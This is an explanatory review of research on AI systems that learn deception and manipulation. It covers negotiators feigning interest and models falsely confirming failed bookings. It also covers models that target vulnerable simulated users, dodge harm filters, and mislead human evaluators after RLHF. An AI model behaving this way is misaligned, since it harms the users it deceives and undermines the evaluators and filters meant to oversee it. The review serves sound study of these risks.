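In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a program to bargain in English. Two players chat about how to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and cannot see each other's values. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

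The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then froze one copy and used reinforcement learning to train another against it. When both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language. Freezing one kept the conversation readable, but it also meant the frozen copy never learned to resist the other's tactics.

Some versions of the program also planned ahead by drafting ten possible replies, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the reply with the highest expected score. This planning also relied on a simulated partner, because the program predicted the other side's answers with its own model of human conversation.

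The programs that pursued points began to feign interest in worthless items so that they could later concede them. In one conversation with a person, the program valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books, and then offered to take just the hats. The person accepted, and the program got all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this but did not count them. Feigned interest in the books is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary high opening bid.

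They did measure exploitation in general. The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Negotiator | Score with frozen partner | Deals with frozen partner | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
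| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points against the frozen partner but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The version that combined reinforcement learning with planning outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but did no better than plain imitation. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points. If people had accepted deals as often as the frozen partner did, it would have averaged about 7.6 overall (original calculation).

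People walked away because the program was stubborn. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked better on the frozen partner than on people, who often chose to get nothing rather than give in. It also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human conversations that such openings usually end the bargaining. The scores combine all these tactics, so they don't show whether feigned interest worked better or worse on people than on the frozen partner.

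### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Many chatbots ask users for a thumbs up or thumbs down, and companies have commercial reasons to train on these ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn from them, using simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
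|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket or table | No mention that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

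The booking conversations are the most direct test of deception, because the model claimed that a failed booking had succeeded and the user could not see the failure. A model can also deceive by leaving out the drawbacks of a risky action. The other two kinds of conversation mostly involve manipulation through flattery and encouragement.

The learner was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, already safety-trained model from Meta. An unchanging copy of the same model usually played the user, but GPT-4o-mini played the user for the risky actions because Llama was not realistic enough. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the learner to produce more replies like the thumbs-up examples and fewer like the thumbs-down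 ones, then collected new conversations.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Before training, the learner had seldom behaved badly, except in some conversations about risky actions. Within a few rounds, it began giving harmful replies, which became more extreme. The same happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

The design favoured this result, because the booking tool consistently failed and taking a harmful action led users to give better ratings. Williams and colleagues call both features unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it would.

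### Finding the vulnerable 2 per cent

In real therapy conversations, many people would rate honest advice more highly than encouragement to drink or steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of simulated users. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write profiles in which some users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and others were independent. The learner could read these profiles. The two groups also rated replies under different instructions, so that only the vulnerable users rewarded replies that encouraged their harmful urges.

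Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This kind of targeting can benefit a speaker who can recognise gullible listeners, however rare those listeners are.

Profiles that describe a user as gullible make vulnerable users easy to identify, so the researchers also tried other cues, this time with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the only cue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with users described as gullible.

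In another version, the two groups began with identical messages and profiles, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Such mistakes would matter more if only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, because nearly all of them would be made with users who punish harmful replies. The experiments with weaker cues do not show whether the model would still target vulnerable users if they were that rare.

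The colour experiment also shows that "vulnerable" has little to do with psychology here. A simulated user is vulnerable because its instructions make it reward harmful replies, and the model learns whatever cue goes with those rewards. The experiment doesn't show whether real people who would reward such replies show equally clear cues.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. The tests were also poor at detecting the behaviour, since ratings-based training often left the scores unchanged, and the model that targeted 2 per cent of users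 scored the same as the original.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly best. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking conversations it changed how the model deceived users. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these nudges, even though its instructions explained that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

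In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully, apparently by generalising from the borderline replies that remained. In games, retraining a victim against one attack often led attackers to find a similar one. Here the filter blocked one way of earning a good rating, but the simulated user, which had not changed, still rewarded other ways.

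Asking the model to reason before replying did not help either. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, so it is weak evidence of intent to deceive.

Their study had no real users. They argue that an experiment on real users would be expensive and could be unethical, and they point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on feedback misled human evaluators. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) repeats the basic design with a newer Llama model and 50 therapy scenarios, and varies the proportion of biased to harmless users. Its users are also simulated, so it can test whether the effect depends on the original prompts and model, but not whether it would occur with people.

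### Competing for a simulated audience

The users in these experiments had instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated users without such instructions to test whether deception would appear when a model simply competed for approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

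For each source text, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. The other method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

El and Zou ran each experiment with two audiences. The first was a set of short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The second was a set of profiles listing age, sex, education, income and type of area. In the table, "gain" is the trained model's win rate in direct comparisons with the untrained one, in percentage points above 50. The other columns give the percentage of messages with deceptive content before and after training. Deceptive content means misleading claims about the product in the sales task, and figures that did not appear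 in the source in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model and method | Gain, biographies | Deceptive, biographies | Gain, demographics | Deceptive, demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, imitation | 0.1 | 0.9 → 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 7.8 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Sales | Llama, imitation | 6.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 | 8.8 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 | 7.1 | 2.4 → 3.6 |
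| Elections | Qwen, imitation | 2.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 → 5.8 |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 | 6.6 → 7.1 |
| Elections | Llama, imitation | 4.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 → 5.0 |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 7.1 | 4.9 → 5.0 |
| Social media | Qwen, imitation | 5.4 | 1.7 → 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 → 4.8 |
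| Social media | Llama, imitation | 2.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 → 4.4 |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 → 5.7 |

With the biographical audience, deceptive content rose in ten of the twelve cases. It nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, the largest increase. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. With the demographic audience, two of the six increases in invented figures disappeared and the other four were smaller, although the gains in approval were usually larger. Misleading sales claims rose in every case with both audiences, though one increase is too small to show in the table. Populist language in elections, which El and Zou measured separately, also rose in every case with both audiences.

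El and Zou argue that models become more deceptive as they get better at competing, but their results do not show this consistently. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half in one case while approval hardly changed, and Llama's social media posts became more popular with both audiences as they became more accurate. The paper's summary makes the link look closer by combining results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent.

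Some of the changes are also very small. The 14.0 per cent increase is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products tested (original calculation). GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human checkers on 18 of 20 examples for each kind of deceptive content.

The study also does not show that false statements won approval because the audience believed them. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, not the product description, so they could not tell that one pitch had invented a "soft and flexible silicone material". Training therefore could not penalise the invention. A vivid, specific style may have won the votes, with false details as a side effect.

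El and Zou then tested one of the sales models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the untrained model. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the simulated audience. The trained model's advantage was therefore almost the same with people, at least when they chose between descriptions without spending money. But only about one in 40 of this model's pitches was misleading, so the 49 pitches probably included only one or two misleading ones and provide almost no evidence about whether the deception transferred.

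### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, always with the same AI agent. They scored each simulator out of 100 for how closely it matched people in style, information sharing, questions, reactions to mistakes, success rate and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

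The simulators were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else, whereas people pushed back. They also rated the agent too highly: GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall quality by 18 per cent of the scale. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

The people in that study were playing customers with assigned goals, so they had no reason to lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen had a simulator write the customer's next message given the conversation up to a certain point. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

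The simulated messages were 0.40 steps too keen for customers who did not buy, but only 0.09 steps too keen for those who eventually did. The non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of their real messages but only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. The simulator mostly turned refusals and brush-offs into questions about price, and did not invent purchases.

Even a perfect simulator would produce some difference between the two groups. A real customer knows how interested they are, while a simulator has only the earlier conversation and a profile, so it will tend to overestimate the interest of people who later don't buy. Chen found that telling the simulator it could be bored or impatient cut its average error to a fifth but barely changed the gap between the groups. The remaining gap may therefore come more from missing information than from excessive politeness.

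The original average error would still mislead a learner. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers kept considering the purchase, compared with 45 per cent of real ones. A learner rewarded for keeping customers interested would overvalue pressure. One rewarded only for completed sales might be less affected, but Chen tested single replies, so the error could grow over a whole conversation.

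Simulators can also be harder to fool than the people they represent. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how real and simulated chatbot users reply after the assistant challenges or endorses their opinion. Its main GPT simulator changed its level of pushback much less than people did, and often just restated its request. Its pushback depended more on whether the assistant was factually wrong, and it even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

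Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. Showing the main simulator real examples did not help. Telling it to limit its knowledge made it respond more to disagreement, but it still checked facts.

### Tricks that fail on people and tricks that work

If a simulated user is more gullible than real people, the model learns tricks that don't work on real people. The negotiator's repeated demands are the best example, because they wore down the frozen partner but drove people away. Sales pressure learned from simulated customers who never leave would probably drive people away too. A developer would see good results in training and poor ones after release, which is bad for business but limits the harm.

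If the simulated user shares people's weaknesses, tricks learned against it will also work on people. Neither a real customer nor a simulated one can see that a booking has failed, so a false confirmation should fool both. A shopper reading an online pitch may likewise have no way to check what a phone case is made of. The real and simulated customers differ only later, when the real one arrives at the airport or opens the parcel and can discover the deception.

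Making simulated users more realistic therefore removes the rewards for tricks that work only on simulators, but it can also make the remaining deception more effective on people. In the booking example, it would be better to have the simulated traveller rate the assistant after reaching the airport. The traveller would then stop rewarding the lie, even if it was just as trusting during the conversation.

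Some recent work on simulators aims mainly at realistic language. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to write messages that a larger model could not tell from a real user's. When people had to pick the real message from a pair, they chose the simulator's 57 per cent of the time in chatbot conversations and 50 per cent in Reddit discussions. However, a simulator that sounds like a person can still give in more easily than a person would.

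The judge in this training was itself a fixed opponent. In early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the reward.

In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to make simulated users resist pressure. They wrote 220 test cases in which an agent uses one of 11 tactics, such as false urgency or an appeal to money already spent. Ordinary simulators often gave in. Qwen3-32B scored 43 for handling these tactics when it answered directly and 53 when it reasoned first. A version that the researchers had trained to recognise traps and argue back scored 75.

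GPT-4o gave these scores, which were not compared with how often real people resist the same tactics. A simulator that rewards itself for spotting every trap may be harder to manipulate than most customers. Training against it should discourage crude pressure, but a model could still learn tactics outside the 11 kinds.

A third approach is to vary how simulated people form beliefs. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built a game from old London criminal trials, in which a prosecutor presents evidence and a court estimates the chance of guilt. By default, large language models changed their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, which people often fail to do. The researchers therefore instructed models to follow equations that psychologists and economists use to describe human errors. One of them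 is:

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the court starts with a 20 per cent estimate of guilt and then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian court moves to 50 per cent. A court that underreacts to evidence, with β at one half, moves only to 33 per cent, while one that neglects its starting estimate, with α at one half, moves to 67 per cent. (These numbers are original.)

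Large models could follow such equations from instructions alone. Small ones needed training, which reduced their errors by 26.5 per cent on settings not included in the training. These results measure the simulators' fit to the equations and don't show how closely they match human players.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to persuade these simulated courts. Models trained on a variety of courts changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those trained only on Bayesian courts, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. The models improved at persuasion in general rather than deception, but the result fits those of population training in games.

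## Whether people behave like fixed opponents

A person who catches a lie may stop trusting the liar, which a frozen model cannot do. But people can learn and still be predictable. If most people react to the same experiences in similar ways, a learner can treat that reaction as part of its environment, as it can with an opponent with finite memory. Tricks learned against a model of people should then work on real people, as long as the model captures how they react and they keep reacting that way.

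### Steering choices with a model of human play

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this directly with three simple games. For each game, they fitted a neural network to the choices of people who had played it under ordinary conditions. They froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The adversary then faced new people recruited online.

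In the first game, a participant repeatedly chooses between two squares. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will give a small reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and it scores whenever the participant picks one particular square, the target. Against this adversary, the network, which was fitted to data from 484 people, picked the target 76.4 per cent of the time, and 157 new people picked it 70 per cent of the time. An unbiased player would pick the target half the time, so the adversary's effect on people was about three quarters of its effect on the network (original calculation).

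The adversary put rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and on the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one. For example, some simulated players went back to the target after finding no reward on the other square, and the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. Such tactics probably made people believe that the target was more rewarding, but the study measured only their choices.

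These tactics depended on an accurate model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against the Q-learning algorithm. Facing this adversary, Q-learning picked the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the network fitted to people picked it only 58.1 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on that network got Q-learning to pick the target only 55.2 per cent of the time. A developer with a poor model of people could therefore lose most of the effect.

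Research on images also suggests that attacks designed for machines are much less effective on people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that pictures altered to fool neural networks also influence how people classify them, but far less than they influence the networks.

The second game tests attention. Participants press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, but not how many there were, and it could not see how anyone responded. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols late in the game, when people were already more likely to make errors, so it manipulated them through lapses of attention rather than deception.

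The third game comes closest to learned deception. In each of ten rounds, the participant receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The amount sent triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. An adversary playing the trustee to maximize its profit learned to repay generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned slightly less from people than from the network, but significantly more than in the comparison games with random play. Its early generosity suggested an intention to share that it did not follow through on, much like the truthful messages before the delayed lie in the Paris experiment. Again, the study recorded how much people invested but not what they expected.

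The people in this game adapted by investing more after a generous repayment and less after a stingy one. The adversary profited because it had learned how they adapt. The results do not show whether the same people would have reacted differently in a second game, after seeing how the first one ended.

Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that their networks were trained only on ordinary play, so they may predict poorly in the unusual situations an adversary pushes players into. They suggest refitting the networks to people's responses to the adversary, training a new adversary, and repeating. A learner trained this way could keep up with people who change, provided it collected new data as fast as they changed.

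### Beating a copy of human Diplomacy players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances as they compete to control Europe. Gray, Lerer and colleagues studied a version without messages between players in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). They trained a neural network to imitate people's moves in 46,148 online games, froze it, and then used reinforcement learning to train an exploiter against six copies of it. The exploiter scored at least 54 per cent, whereas seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

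The exploiter never played people, so this result shows only that the copy had weaknesses. Two of the world's leading players also tried to exploit the copy, and their average score was 22.5 per cent over 35 games in which one of them played against six copies. The exploiter may have practised more and calculated better than they did, but it may also have found mistakes that the copy makes and the people it imitates do not.

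The copy was also a poor stand-in for people who adapt. A person might hold a betrayal against another player for several rounds, but the copy could not, because it chose its moves from only the current position, the position one round of moves earlier, and the orders given since then. Training against it therefore gave an exploiter no evidence that breaking an alliance has lasting consequences.

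Another program in the study, SearchBot, did play people. Each turn, it approximates an equilibrium for the current moves, assuming that everyone will play like the copy afterwards. SearchBot scored 52.7 per cent against six copies and, under the same scoring rule, 30.9 per cent in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website. Its lead over an average player was therefore less than half as large against people (original calculation). Adaptation is only one possible reason, because the website's players also differed from the copy, and from each other, in skill and style.

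A simpler program that played a best response to the copy on each turn did even better against six copies, scoring 69.3 per cent. But it scored only 11.1 per cent against six SearchBots, worse than an average player. All these scores measure exploitation in general. Players can feint with their moves in this version of the game, but Gray and colleagues did not count feints.

### Learning to win people's approval

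Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to score well with the second model. If the second model reproduces a weakness in the human judgements, the language model can learn to exploit it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the resulting answers also mislead people. In one task, a small language model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more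 for correct decisions.

For the passage questions, the researchers used two stand-ins for people. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from the preferences of users of a public chatbot site. For the programs, they used a simple script that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because in a pilot study the students had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The script's verdicts matched people's almost as well as people's matched each other's.

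| Task and stand-in | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judges of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first case, evaluators were then wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

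The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments with subtle flaws. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests without being correct. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, this meets the definition of deception used here, because training rewarded answers for making a judge accept something false. The models learned this deception against a fixed stand-in for human evaluators, and it also worked on people who had played no part in the training.

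The evaluators had little chance to adapt, because they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training and so could not learn to distrust the trained one. More time would probably have helped them too, since the passages were about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) long. An automatic detection method that identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly did no better than chance on these misleading answers.

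Later work supports parts of this account but does not repeat the experiment. Williams and colleagues showed that direct user ratings can teach deception too, using simulated users who rewarded false booking confirmations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how a bias in people's preferences can pass into the reward and then into a model's behaviour. It studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users, which is often closer to manipulation than to deception.

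In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably weakened other rewards that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the new version. This was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI had changed several things at once, but it suggests that sycophancy can win approval in individual conversations and still provoke a public reaction within days.

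### Whether people notice during a conversation

Several experiments in 2026 measured how far language models can change people's minds in conversation. Most measured persuasion, which is not always manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The models were also following instructions to persuade, and had not trained against a model of the participants. The results therefore show how susceptible people are, but not whether a strategy learned in training transfers to them.

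*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first study, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 12.9 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, while elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points more.

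Another of their studies measured behaviour by having participants talk either to a language model or to a professional canvasser from a British fundraising firm, then letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, which is ordinary persuasion if the facts are right.

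Some claims were inaccurate, and people were poor at noticing. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The number of claims mattered most. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

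The models' advantage was also statistically significant on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, although it was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The advantage extends beyond one company's system. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. A weakness that most people share is easy to learn to exploit, because the learner does not have to identify susceptible people first.

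*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring deception. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued either for or against the theory, and in most versions it had permission to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it did.

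Suspicion does help when people are warned that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that chatbots persuade people less after disclosing this intent. In one version, participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation began. Labels that say only that AI wrote a message, and not whether it is meant to persuade, seem to do much less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were, even though most people believed the labels.

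### Repeated encounters

People can be much harder to exploit when they can see and respond to the result of each move. Experiments on extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma show this, though they involve no deception. An extortionate player makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the benefit for itself.

Take the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector), with nothing for a lone cooperator. Suppose that a program cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. In the long run, the two players earn (original calculation):

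program's earnings = 1 + 2.4q

partner's earnings = 1 + 0.8q

Let q be the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates. A partner who cares only about money should always cooperate, which earns the partner 1.8 per round and the program 3.4. A partner who cooperates only half the time earns 0.4 less per round and reduces the program's earnings by 1.2. If q falls below 83 per cent, the program earns less than the 3 per round it would get from mutual cooperation.

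In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous programs did. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which reduced their own earnings and the programs' earnings even more. Hilbe and colleagues attribute this refusal to a strong concern for fairness.

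In theory, extortion should work on an opponent that adapts to increase its own earnings. It did poorly here because people were willing to pay to punish unfairness. A learner trained against an accurate model of these people would have met the same resistance and could have learned to demand less. The trustee in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues learned something similar, repaying people enough to keep them investing until near the end.

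Other experiments show that extortion can be profitable despite resistance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had people play each other. Attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

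Resistance may also fail to change the exploiter's behaviour. In the 49-round games in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players could earn a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner. Extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous players did, because their partners often defected in response. But the bonus made extortion worthwhile, and the extortionate players did not become more cooperative in later rounds. A learner rewarded for beating its opponent rather than for its total earnings would have a similar reason to keep extorting.

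In all these games, people could see when their partner had treated them badly. Deception hides bad treatment, at least for a while. Many receivers in the Paris experiment stayed trusting even after the delayed lie was revealed.

### Influence over weeks and months

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied covert influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

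Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot concealed its purpose, but the study measured changes in attitude, so it does not show whether the chatbot gave anyone a false belief about the policy.

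The covert chatbot's effect may have been small because people ignored or resisted its arguments, or because they heard few of them. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, whereas the covert chatbot could argue about it only when the subject came up. The experiment therefore changed both the secrecy and the amount of persuasion. Velez and colleagues emphasise that chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the political risk.

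Covert influence can work well when the conversation is already about the decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants. The chatbots' persuasion had a large effect, so secrecy alone does not explain the small effect that Velez and colleagues found. But the two studies differ in more than the amount of exposure, since people probably care less about which free book they get than about their political views.

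Even strong effects can fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, a median of ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. People may have seen through the arguments, but they may also have forgotten them or heard others. A deceiver that needs only one donation or sale gets it before the effect fades. One that needs a lasting change of mind would have to keep repeating the attempt, which gives people more chances to notice the deception.

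### How a society finds out

Whole communities can also be slow to react if nobody tells them what is happening. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, 34 undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. Some used invented identities, and they tailored their arguments to details such as age and political orientation, inferred from users' earlier posts.

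The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in late April. Users and moderators then objected strongly, and Reddit banned the accounts. Some users may have been suspicious earlier, but the community as a whole could act only once it knew about the experiment.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. People may be more wary outside the laboratory, or AI persuaders may seldom get enough of their attention, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider a serious obstacle. Successful covert campaigns would also be the hardest to find, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that people resist them.

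Memory helps protect people only if they learn that they were deceived and can identify the source. In the extortion experiments, people got that information after every round and fought back, even when doing so lowered their own payoffs. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment could not tell which model had written an answer, and the Reddit users did not know that some of their partners were machines. People in these positions can be almost as easy to exploit as a frozen model, even though they can learn. Telling them afterwards can still undo some of the harm. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the false beliefs their models had created.
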